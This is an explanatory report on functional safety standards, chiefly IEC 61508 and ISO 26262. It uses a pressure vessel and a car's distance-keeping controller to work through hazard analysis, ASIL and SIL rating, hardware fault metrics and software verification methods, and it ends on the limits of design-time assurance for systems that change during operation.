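# Functional safety standards and systems that change while operating: ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and the limits of design-time assurance

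## Functional safety, its terms and its family of standards

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on electronic and programmable equipment working correctly or failing without hurting anyone. Examples of such equipment include a refinery's shutdown system, a railway signal, and the electronics that help steer and brake a car. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts it to road vehicles. Both standards specify what engineers must do, and what evidence they must produce, before people rely on the equipment to protect them.

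Many safety measures fall outside the field. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introductory IEC report, gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is a case of functional safety, because it has to act at the right moment. Special insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it only has to be in place.

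### Hazard, risk and safety function

In one example, a compressor feeds gas into a steel vessel in a chemical plant. IEC (2010) defines a hazard, in the standard's definitions, as a "potential source of harm", which here is the gas under pressure. The hazardous event is the vessel bursting. Whether anyone is then harmed depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

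The designers can lower the risk with a thicker wall or a fence. They can also fit a protection system with a pressure sensor, a small computer and a shutdown valve on the feed line. When the reading passes a set limit, the computer closes the valve, which brings the vessel to a safe state. Closing the valve within a stated time when the pressure passes that limit is a safety function, meaning a function intended to prevent or limit a hazardous event. The plant also has an ordinary control system that regulates the pressure from day to day, and the safety function guards against malfunctions in that system, among other events.

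In electric power steering, a motor adds to the driver's steering force. The hazard is that the motor turns the wheels when the driver has not asked it to, and the hazardous event is the car leaving its lane at speed. A suitable safety function compares the motor's force with what the driver's hands are doing and disconnects the motor if the two disagree. The driver then steers without its help. This check runs many times a second, while the shutdown valve may go years before its first real demand. A moving car also does not always have a safe state as simple as a closed valve. IEC notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. This is true of a car steering itself on a motorway with nobody's hands on the wheel.

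Functional safety is concerned only with dangerous failures, and hazard analysis is the search for them. An engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, while a wheel that comes off at speed is a dangerous failure, as the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2008) points out in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*.

Ladkin criticises the official definitions of safety and risk. IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as the risk that people accept given "the current values of society". When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, but people accepted the risk and kept driving, so German roads were safe by that definition. He also finds the definition of risk ambiguous. A regular cyclist is certain to suffer a scratch sooner or later and has a small chance of being killed, so it is unclear which severity goes with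 which probability. Engineers have a workable answer to this second objection. Mary Ann Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, her course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treats each hazardous event *i* separately and writes its risk as *F*ᵢ × *C*ᵢ, where *F*ᵢ is the event's frequency and *C*ᵢ is a list of its possible consequences. The first objection remains, because how much risk is tolerable is a social decision that engineers have to get from outside the standard.

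### Random hardware faults and systematic faults

Martyn Thomas (2017) recalls that accidents in older refineries, which had manual valves and pressure gauges, typically began with a corroded pipe or a sticking valve, and the safety of the whole plant depended on the reliability of single components. Protection systems used electromechanical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, many engineers then had doubts about using the new controllers for safety, because relay logic was easier to understand and verify, and a software fault could stay hidden for years until particular operating conditions triggered it. Software was also easier to change, and each change might introduce a new fault.

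These doubts stem from a distinction on which the standards rest. A random hardware fault is a physical failure that occurs at an unpredictable time, such as a seal wearing through or a soldered joint cracking. A large population of parts still fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate by counting failures. If 1,000 identical pressure sensors run for ten years, about 88 million sensor-hours, and nine of them fail dangerously, the estimated failure rate λ is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability that one sensor fails within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or roughly one in 1,100 over a year. Duplication reduces the risk of failure. If each of two independent channels fails to respond once in a hundred demands, both fail together once in ten thousand.

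A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. For example, the vessel's software might discard, as electrical noise, any reading that jumps by more than five bar in one cycle. This does no harm in normal service, but in a runaway reaction every reading jumps that much, so the software discards them all and the valve stays open. The same failure will happen every time, in every plant that runs the same program. ISO's 2013 technical report on reliability modelling, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Random Failure*, describes such failures as deterministic, meaning that they occur with a probability of 1 once certain conditions hold.

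How often those conditions arise is uncertain and depends on the plant as much as on the program. An engineer could estimate a failure rate from the triggering conditions, but once those are known it is simpler to remove the fault. The rate could also be estimated from a long record of operation under the same mix of conditions, but that record loses its value when the program or its use changes. Engineers therefore usually assign no failure rate to a systematic fault. All software faults are systematic, because programs do not wear out.

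Duplication does little against them. John Brazendale of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained in the 1990s that an error in a software specification makes duplicated parts fail at the same moment. Designers can have a second team write the second channel in another language, but he doubted that this achieves much for software, because most of the mistakes are in the specification, which both teams work from.

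The standards use a convention in place of a measured probability of systematic failure. IEC concedes that this probability "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets a developer claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the developer has met all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. The convention is a judgement drawn from industrial experience, and nobody has measured the result as they can measure a sensor's failure rate. Most of the evidence for software is therefore about how people specified, wrote and checked one particular program.

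### Integrity level, lifecycle and safety case

An integrity level expresses how much depends on a safety function. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. ISO 26262 uses an automotive scale from ASIL A to ASIL D. Strictly, a level belongs to a safety function, not to a whole system. Each SIL has a permitted range of failure probability, but Lundteigen explains that a probability alone would not be enough, because engineers could learn little from it about how to write software, choose tools or organise their work. The level therefore also sets how strict the requirements on these activities are.

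The safety lifecycle is the series of phases, from first concept to decommissioning, that a standard uses to organize its requirements. Hazard analysis comes early because the safety requirements follow from it, and design, validation, operation and modification come later. Ladkin sees a single fixed model as valuable for auditing, because an assessor can go through the phases and check that each necessary activity was done.

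A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the vessel, it might support the claim "the feed closes before the pressure becomes dangerous" with test records for the valve and reviews of the software. In a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2025) names the safety case as one way to show conformity, and ties the argument to a particular system operating "in the intended operational environment".

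### The family of standards

The IEC wrote IEC 61508 to give committees in each industry a common base for their own standards, and to be used directly where no such standard exists. The standard has seven parts. The first four are binding on anyone who claims conformity, and the other three are guidance.

| Standard | Field | Editions | Integrity scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any industry | 1998, 2010 | SIL 1–4 |
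| IEC 61511 | Process plants, such as refineries | 2003, 2016 | SIL 1–4 |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | 2005, 2021 | SIL 1–3 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | 2011, 2018 | ASIL A–D |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles whose functions work as designed but not well enough | 2022 | None |

The first edition of ISO 26262 applied to passenger cars, and the second added trucks, buses and motorcycles. A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a web page of The 61508 Association, an industry group. Voting on the first part of the new edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to the project record of IEC (2026). The 2010 edition applies until the third is published.

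Unlike the other standards in the table, ISO 21448 covers what ISO calls the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with hazards that arise because a specification missed a situation, or because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the function. For example, a car may fail to brake in an emergency because its camera did not pick out a white lorry against a bright sky, even though no part has broken and the software works as specified. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, not the normal performance of a function. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver reading a book while the car keeps its lane. Engineers who apply the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design to deal with the known hazardous scenarios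 and test widely to find the unknown ones.

The two partly overlap. A specification that overlooks white lorries also contains a specification mistake, which is a systematic fault under the broad definition above. In practice, the car industry distinguishes the two by whether the system departed from its intended behaviour or the intended behaviour was itself inadequate.

Manufacturers of sensors, valves and controllers mostly work to IEC 61508, since they sell the same product to several industries. Plant owners and the engineering companies that build for them work to IEC 61511 and assemble systems from certified parts. Independent assessors such as exida and the German TÜV companies issue the certificates; IEC does not. The plant owner then has to maintain the assembled system for ten to thirty years, sometimes longer. Carmakers and their suppliers use ISO 26262.

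All these standards are voluntary in form, and IEC describes its publications as recommendations, but law gives the standards some of their force. In Britain, Ladkin reports, HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has met its legal duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Felix Redmill of Newcastle University made a weaker claim in *Safety standards*, an article in the trade magazine Process Engineering. He said that HSE does not demand the standard, but that a company that uses it may find the regulator easier to persuade. The two accounts are consistent if HSE judges companies against the standard without requiring them to use it. In the European Union, a product that follows a standard "harmonised" under a directive is presumed to meet that directive. IEC 62061 has had that status for machinery, but IEC 61508 has it under no directive, as the consultancy Gofore's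 article *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes. Much of the remaining pressure to follow the standards comes from contracts and liability. A carmaker can write ISO 26262 into its supply contracts, and a company that ignored the recognised standard would have to justify that decision in court after an accident.

### Design time, runtime and change

Design time is everything before a system enters service: specification, development, testing, assessment and release. Runtime is when the system is operating in its real environment. After release, a system can change by modification or adaptation. A modification is a change made by people, such as an engineer raising the vessel's pressure limit from 10 to 11 bar, or a carmaker sending a software update to a million cars overnight. An adaptation is a change that a system makes to itself while operating, such as the vessel's controller working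 out a new pressure limit from recent readings. It can affect the system's parameters, its structure, the partners it works with or a model it has learned. Somebody decides on a modification and can have it assessed before it takes effect, but an adaptation may take effect within a second without anyone deciding on it or having it assessed.

Nearly all the evidence that the standards require comes from design time, and it supports a claim about runtime only if the running system is the one that was assessed. A modification visibly breaks that link, and engineers can restore it by revisiting the analysis and tests. An adaptation may break it even though no component has failed and the program is running exactly as written. It is then unclear how much of the original evidence still holds, and how far checks during operation can replace the rest. These checks may be monitors that override a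 bad command, safety guarantees approved in advance under stated conditions, or data from systems already in service.

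## What ISO 26262 requires before a vehicle is released

ISO 26262 sets out the steps a carmaker follows from a plain description of a vehicle function to the decision to start production. A distance-keeping controller, which holds a car at a safe gap behind the vehicle in front on a motorway, illustrates how these steps fit together. A radar measures the gap and how fast it is closing. The controller also has a braking model, which estimates how hard the car can brake on the current road surface, and it adjusts this model as the surface changes. It uses the radar measurements and the model to work out when braking must begin, then sends a request to the brakes.

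A car can slow by about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and perhaps 5 m/s² on a wet road. Its stopping distance from speed *v* at deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*). At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), that is 69 metres on the dry road and 111 metres on the wet one. A controller that mistook the wet road for a dry one would start braking about 40 metres too late.

### Item definition

The maker first writes an item definition. An item is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a function at the level of the whole vehicle. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that the definition covers the item's normal behaviour, limits and interfaces, but not how engineers will build it. An item must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. For the distance-keeping item, the definition might state that the function works between 30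 and 130 km/h, that the driver watches the road throughout, and that a separate brake system carries out the item's requests.

The definition also determines which failures the standard covers. ISO 26262 applies if the controller brakes late because a software task overran its time slot, but a fault-free radar that cannot pick out a motorcycle in heavy spray falls under ISO 21448. The first edition (ISO, 2011) gives adaptive cruise control, which is closely related to the distance-keeping controller, as an example of a system whose nominal (fault-free) performance is out of scope.

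Schildbach doubts that anyone can write a complete item definition for a highly automated car. Roads, weather, animals and other drivers combine in so many ways that the number of requirements becomes enormous. As a partial remedy, he proposes restricting such a car to well-defined environments.

### Hazard analysis and the ASIL

Analysts next look for ways the item could malfunction and hurt someone. The standard prescribes no method for this. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, used two methods. One was a hazard and operability study, in which analysts combine each function with guidewords such as "loss", "less than intended" and "not requested". *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues,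 2022) applied the same technique to trucks that follow one another in a platoon, and its guidewords include "late". Combining "late" with the braking function gives the hazard followed here, a car that brakes too late at motorway speed.

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary queue, and the controller should start braking at the last moment that still allows a full stop. If it starts *t* seconds late, the car hits the queue at a speed of √(2*avt*). On the dry road, a half-second delay means an impact at 59 km/h, and a one-second delay means an impact at 83 km/h.

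The analysts rate this hazardous event on three scales. The definitions below follow the versions that Pezzano and colleagues reproduce from the standard.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure to the driving situation (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
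| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Monthly or more often, or 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | – |

A collision at 83 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. Many people follow other traffic on a motorway every day, which makes the exposure E4. A driver who is watching the road will usually see the queue and brake, so the analysts choose C2.

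The standard lists the ASIL for each combination in a table, and Schildbach points out that adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or any rating of zero, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary engineering practice is enough. The distance-keeping hazard scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, or ASIL C. If the maker sells the same function in a car that nobody supervises, controllability becomes C3 and the total rises to 10, making the hazard ASIL D even though the radar, software and road are unchanged.

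The hard cases lie between these two, where a driver is supposed to supervise but does not. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. They therefore analysed partly automated cars twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, which they treated as foreseeable misuse. They found no clear guidance in the standard for cars that drive themselves without a human fallback, so they adopted C3 as the most cautious choice.

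The platooning study shows how much an ASIL depends on such assumptions. In its supported version, every truck had a driver and the gap was at least 1.4 seconds. The team was preparing a three-hour demonstration with expert drivers, and assumed that they would respond within 1.8 seconds and that each truck's separate emergency braking system would work. Only two of the 43 combinations of malfunction and situation received an ASIL, both involving a truck that braked when it should not have. Braking too weakly or not at all received none. The team also analysed a future version with driverless following trucks and gaps as short as 0.3 seconds. They identified 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D, and concluded that the trucks would need ASIL D systems to control braking.

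Rating exposure also takes judgement. Pezzano and colleagues rated gentle motorway braking, up to 2 m/s², as E4, but braking between 5.1 and 8 m/s² as E1, because drivers rarely need it. If the analysts of the distance-keeping controller described their situation as "traffic ahead requires braking at 8 m/s²", the same hazard would score 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 and have no ASIL. ISO 26262 forbids analysts to divide situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately, but people still have to judge whether a drop is inappropriate.

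### From safety goal to technical requirements

Each hazardous event with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that states an objective without naming a technology. Here it might read, "The car shall not brake too late for a vehicle ahead (ASIL C)." When one goal covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them.

The functional safety concept describes what the item must do to meet the goal when something fails, and it names a safe state. If the driver is attentive and the road is clear, the item can switch off and sound a warning. This would be a poor response halfway through an approach to a queue of traffic, because the driver needs a second or more to react. The concept might therefore require a backup that requests firm braking by itself until the driver has taken over.

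The concept must also specify how quickly this has to happen. If the controller normally starts braking half a second before the last possible moment, the car has a margin of about 17 metres. A fault that stops the braking request can then last half a second before a collision becomes unavoidable. The system must detect the fault and start the backup within this period, which the standard calls the fault-tolerant time interval.

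Schildbach criticises ISO 26262 for assuming that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has switched itself off. A driverless car has to keep driving until it can stop somewhere sensible. Brewer and colleagues call a system that does this "fail-operational". It keeps its essential functions after any first electronic fault, whereas a "fail-safe" system detects the fault and moves to a safe state. Two controllers may be enough for a fail-safe design, because the system can stop whenever they disagree. A fail-operational design generally needs more redundancy, because it has to keep working after one controller fails.

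The technical safety concept assigns the requirements to particular hardware and software. For example, the main processor might have to send a new braking request every 20 milliseconds, while a watchdog circuit on a separate chip starts the backup if no request arrives for 60 milliseconds. The watchdog cannot detect a request that arrives on time but contains the wrong value, so another requirement might have two processor cores make the same calculation and compare results. Like other forms of duplication, this catches a random fault in one core but not a mistake in the program.

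Every requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal above it, unless the designers use decomposition. Decomposition splits a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each able to meet it alone, and gives them lower ASILs. For example, an ASIL C requirement can become one at ASIL B and one at ASIL A. Programs that share a processor must all meet the highest ASIL among them, unless the designers can show that a less critical program cannot interfere with a more critical one. Schildbach lists the usual protections, such as a memory unit that stops one program from overwriting another's data.

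### Hardware targets

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults. The unit is the FIT, which is one failure in a billion hours, so 100 FIT is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Rate of safety-goal violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
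| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

At ASIL B the standard recommends these values but does not require them.

A single-point fault violates the safety goal directly because no safety mechanism covers it. A residual fault does the same because it falls in the part that a mechanism misses. If λ stands for a failure rate, and the sums run over all the safety-related hardware, the single-point fault metric is

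1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ.

A latent fault does no harm by itself, but neither the mechanisms nor the driver notices it. A dead watchdog is an example, since it matters only when the main processor also fails. The latent fault metric is

1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual).

Suppose the parts of the distance-keeping item have a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. At ASIL C, single-point and residual faults may account for at most 30 FIT, and latent faults for at most a fifth of the remaining 970 FIT, or 194 FIT. At ASIL D the limits fall to 10 FIT and 99 FIT. Those 10 FIT would use up the whole permitted rate of violations, so the designers would have to do better than the percentage alone requires. They divide the permitted rate among the components. Schildbach gives the example of a ready-made control unit whose safety manual states a rate of 3 FIT, which leaves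 the rest for the other parts.

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours. In that time, random hardware faults would violate the safety goal 40 times at the ASIL C limit and four times at the ASIL D limit, though few of these violations would happen just as the car approached a queue. Schildbach considers the permitted rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but he also says that they are development targets and that systems built to the standard have far lower failure rates.

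### Software methods

Software has no corresponding failure rate. Part 6 of the standard (ISO, 2018) instead has engineers specify the software safety requirements, design the architecture, design and write the individual units, verify and then integrate them, and test the finished software on its target hardware. Part 6 also covers configurable software, whose behaviour engineers adjust with data. The initial friction values in the braking model would count as such data.

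For many of these steps, the standard has a table of methods with a recommendation for each ASIL. The mark "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The following examples are from the tables for verifying software units.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
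| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection tests | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | + | + | + | ++ |

The last three rows concern structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests run. Suppose the controller contains the rule "if the gap is below the limit and the gap is closing, request braking". Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, and one test with a short, closing gap is enough. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the rule does not trigger. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: a short gap that is closing, a short gap that is not closing, and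 a long gap that is closing.

The maker has some choice in how to apply a table. ISO (2011) explains that some entries are consecutive, and the maker applies all of them as recommended for the ASIL or justifies a substitute. Other entries are alternatives, from which the maker chooses a suitable combination and justifies the choice. The coverage measures are alternatives, and at ASIL C the team would normally choose branch coverage and explain any branch that its tests never reached. David Ward of the engineering company HORIBA MIRA still sees "tick box" attitudes in the industry. In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2024) stresses that the standard specifies what engineers need to do but not necessarily how.

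High coverage also does not show that the specification is complete. If the specification omitted snow, tests could exercise every branch of the program without revealing the omission, because there would be no code to handle snow.

### Integration, validation and release

Engineers then assemble the item in stages, putting the software on its hardware, joining the parts into a system and installing the system in a vehicle. At each stage they test it against the corresponding requirements. Fault injection is particularly useful because it shows whether the safety mechanisms work. Brewer and colleagues build each test scenario from a safety goal, a driving situation, a fault to introduce and the safe behaviour they expect. For the distance-keeping item, engineers might drive towards a foam target at 120 km/h, freeze the main processor's output and check that the backup starts braking within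 half a second.

Safety validation checks whether the safety goals were right and whether the complete vehicle meets them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places the validation criteria in the functional safety concept, which is written much earlier. Validation also tests the assumptions behind the ASIL. If fewer than 90% of ordinary drivers in a trial avoided the queue after a late request, the C2 rating would be wrong and the goal would need ASIL D.

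The standard also requires checks on the work, called confirmation measures. Confirmation reviews examine key documents such as the hazard analysis. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its planned process, and a functional safety assessment evaluates whether the item achieves functional safety. The required independence rises with the ASIL. At ASIL C, the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the development team. At ASIL D, the assessor must come from a different department or organisation and be independent of the team in management, resources and authority over release. A carmaker's own staff can meet both conditions, so ISO 26262 does not require an outside certifier.

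The people responsible for release rely on the assessment and on the safety case, which brings together the argument and evidence. They record their decision in a release for production report, which ISO (2011) requires before production can start. A manufacturer that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless its plan shows that the requirement does not apply or an assessor has examined the reasons for not meeting it.

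The standard calls the documented results of all these steps work products. In order of production, the main ones are:

| When | Main work products |
|---|---|
| Concept | Safety plan, item definition, hazard analysis with safety goals, functional safety concept |
| System design | Technical safety requirements and concept, system architecture |
| Hardware development | Hardware safety requirements, design, analyses of the fault metrics and violation rate |
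| Software development | Software safety requirements, architecture, code, verification reports |
| Integration and validation | Integration test reports, safety validation report |
| Before release | Confirmation reports, safety case, release for production report |
| Before and during production | Production control plan, maintenance and repair instructions, information for users, instructions for field observation |
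| In service | Records from maintenance and field monitoring |

### What remains for service

Part 7 applies once development ends. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2018) is 14 pages long, and its clause on operation, service and decommissioning takes up little more than one page. The maker does much of the work for service before any customer drives the car. It has to plan maintenance, write repair instructions, decide what to tell drivers, and arrange how it will learn of problems. For the distance-keeping item, the repair instructions would explain how to realign the radar after a mechanic replaces the bumper.

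Once cars are on the road, the maker's main continuing duty is field monitoring, which means collecting and analysing reports of incidents that may involve functional safety, and acting if it finds a problem. The 2018 edition added safety anomaly management, which requires someone to evaluate a suspicious finding and follow it through to a resolution. If the remedy is a new software version, it goes through change management.

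A component supplier's monitoring often begins with a failed part that a customer has returned. Analog Devices' *Field monitoring and the continuous pursuit of functional safety* describes how the company adds newly discovered failure modes to the templates and component libraries that engineers start from in their next risk analysis. This improves later designs, but a braking request that comes half a second late in the rain may leave no broken part to return. The maker would have to learn of it from complaints, crash reports or recorded data.

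ISO 26262 does not specify which data the car must record or how many late requests are too many. It does not require the maker to keep measuring whether drivers supervise as well as it assumed when it assigned the C2 rating, or to repeat the safety assessment at fixed intervals. A maker can do all of this voluntarily as part of field monitoring, but it also does what the standard requires if it waits for incident reports and investigates them conscientiously.

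### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force while a third is in preparation. According to the catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026, so the ballot runs until early January 2027. ISO's programme gives the same opening date for the ballots on Part 5, which covers hardware, and Part 10, a set of guidelines that ISO describes as purely informative.

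This is about a year earlier than the industry had expected. The July 2026 *Automotive Standards Update* from the consultancy Omnex put the draft ballot in the last quarter of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. At that time ISO still listed Part 1, the vocabulary, as a second working draft. Ward's older estimate of publication in late 2027 now looks more realistic, although national comments on the drafts could still delay it.

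Less is known about the content. Part 3 is due to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The new title matches those of Parts 4, 5 and 6, which cover development at the system, hardware and software levels. It suggests that Part 3 will cover the item beyond its early concept, perhaps as far as validation in the vehicle, but the title alone does not show which clauses will move. Part 7 keeps its name in ISO's work programme. The scope statements for the drafts of Parts 5, 8 and 10 still exclude nominal performance, so the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 appears to remain.

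As work on the new edition began, Ward identified several problems. The idea of an item comes from a time when braking and steering each had their own electronics. In a car with a few central computers, distance-keeping shares processors, sensors and software with many other functions, so it is harder to say where the item ends. Carmakers also want to use large existing programs, such as Linux, that were not developed under ISO 26262. The committee also has to decide how to fit in newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

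Omnex reported that Part 6, on software, had drawn about 300 comments, and published its own list of gaps for the committees to close. The list includes neural networks whose performance drifts and "runtime assurance", which Omnex uses to mean judging risk while the vehicle is driving.

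## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require before start-up and in operation

Most of the requirements in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 apply before start-up, but the two standards require much more work afterwards than ISO 26262 does. This is because the owner of a chemical plant keeps the equipment, employs the people who maintain it, and can shut a valve on purpose to see whether it still closes. A carmaker hands each car to a customer and then learns of faults mainly from repairs and complaints.

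### The sixteen phases

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, which Lundteigen sorts into four groups.

| Group | Phases |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis and requirements | 1 Concept; 2 Overall scope; 3 Hazard and risk analysis; 4 Overall safety requirements; 5 Allocation of the requirements |
| Planning | 6 Operation and maintenance; 7 Validation; 8 Installation and commissioning |
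| Design and implementation | 9 System safety requirements; 10 Realisation; 11 Other risk reduction measures; 12 Installation and commissioning; 13 Safety validation |
| Operation | 14 Operation and maintenance; 15 Modification and retrofit; 16 Decommissioning |

The analysis starts with the "equipment under control". For the gas vessel, this is the compressor, the vessel and the pipes between them. It excludes the protection system, because the analysts first need to know how dangerous the plant would be without one. Suppose the pressure would rise out of control once every two years, and the owner will accept one such event getting past the protection system every 400 years. The system then has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 200, so it may fail on at most one demand in 200. Phase 5 assigns this reduction to the shutdown function. A mechanical relief valve could reduce the remaining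 risk further, but IEC 61508 contains little about such measures.

The planning phases come before the equipment exists. Ladkin illustrates them with a car's wheel nuts. The designers have to decide how often a mechanic will check that the nuts are tight, and how to keep them from loosening between checks. For the vessel, the designers have to decide how often the shutdown valve will be tested. They use that interval in the reliability calculation, so the result holds only if the valve is tested as planned.

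### The SIL bands

Each SIL corresponds to a range of permitted failure. A band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Risk reduction factor (1/PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000–100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000–10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100–1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
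| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10–100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

PFD applies to a function that has to act less than once a year on average, such as the vessel's shutdown. One failure in 200 demands is a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which makes the shutdown a SIL 2 function. PFH applies to functions that act more often or run all the time. It would apply to a distance-keeping controller, which runs as long as the driver leaves it switched on.

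According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that dependable. Railways use SIL 4 for many signalling functions because they have few other systems that could share the risk reduction.

### Calculated reliability for hardware

The evidence for a claimed SIL is of two kinds, a calculation for the hardware and a record of suitable techniques for the software.

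For the calculation, the developer sorts each device's failures by their effect. If the shutdown valve closes when it should stay open, the plant loses production but the vessel is safe. If a pressure sensor freezes at its last reading, the failure is dangerous, but the computer may detect that the reading never changes and close the valve. A valve that has seized open is a dangerous undetected failure, because the fault doesn't show until someone tries to close the valve.

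If λ_S, λ_DD and λ_DU are the rates of safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures, the safe failure fraction is

(λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

IEC 61508 uses this fraction to limit the SIL a designer can claim for a device, however low its calculated PFD. The limit also depends on how well engineers understand the device. Type A devices are simple and fail in known ways, as most valves do. Type B covers everything else, usually including anything with software. The table gives the highest SIL that each arrangement can support. "Duplicated" means the function survives one fault.

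| Safe failure fraction | Type A, single | Type A, duplicated | Type B, single | Type B, duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60–90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90–99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Lundteigen works through a SIL 2 function much like the vessel's. Its pressure sensor is type B with a safe failure fraction of 85%, so the designers have to add a second sensor. The computer (type B, 95%) and the valve (type A, 62%) don't need duplicates.

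Designers can avoid this table if they have failure rates from similar devices in similar surroundings. A single sensor may then be enough, but the calculation has to allow for the uncertainty in the data. The standards do not settle how much operating experience is enough. The certification company exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. Lundteigen adds that an upgrade to the device's hardware or software can invalidate the hours already collected.

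### Graded techniques for software

IEC 61508 has no corresponding calculation for software. It lists development techniques in tables and grades each one for each SIL.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M (mandatory) | The developer must use the technique |
| HR (highly recommended) | The developer uses it or explains why not |
| R (recommended) | The developer may choose another technique with similar capabilities, without explanation |
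| – | No recommendation for or against |
| NR (not recommended) | The standard strongly advises against the technique, and a developer who uses it must justify the choice |

Only the hardware tables use the mandatory grade. For example, they require developers to document every step at every SIL, and the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. The strongest grade in the software tables is HR, which they give to strongly typed programming languages at all four levels because the compiler can catch mistakes such as passing text to a routine that takes a pressure. Automated checks for error-prone language features have no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but are HR at SIL 3 and 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while it runs, is among the techniques graded NR.

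Few plant engineers work through these tables themselves. The maker of a safety controller turns them into a manual and programming tools, and an outside assessor certifies the result. ABB's manual for its 800xA safety controller, which TÜV SÜD certified, allows engineers to program functions up to SIL 3 with diagrams of ready-made blocks, but only up to SIL 2 with step-by-step sequence charts. If a program breaks certain rules, the programming tool will not load it into the controller.

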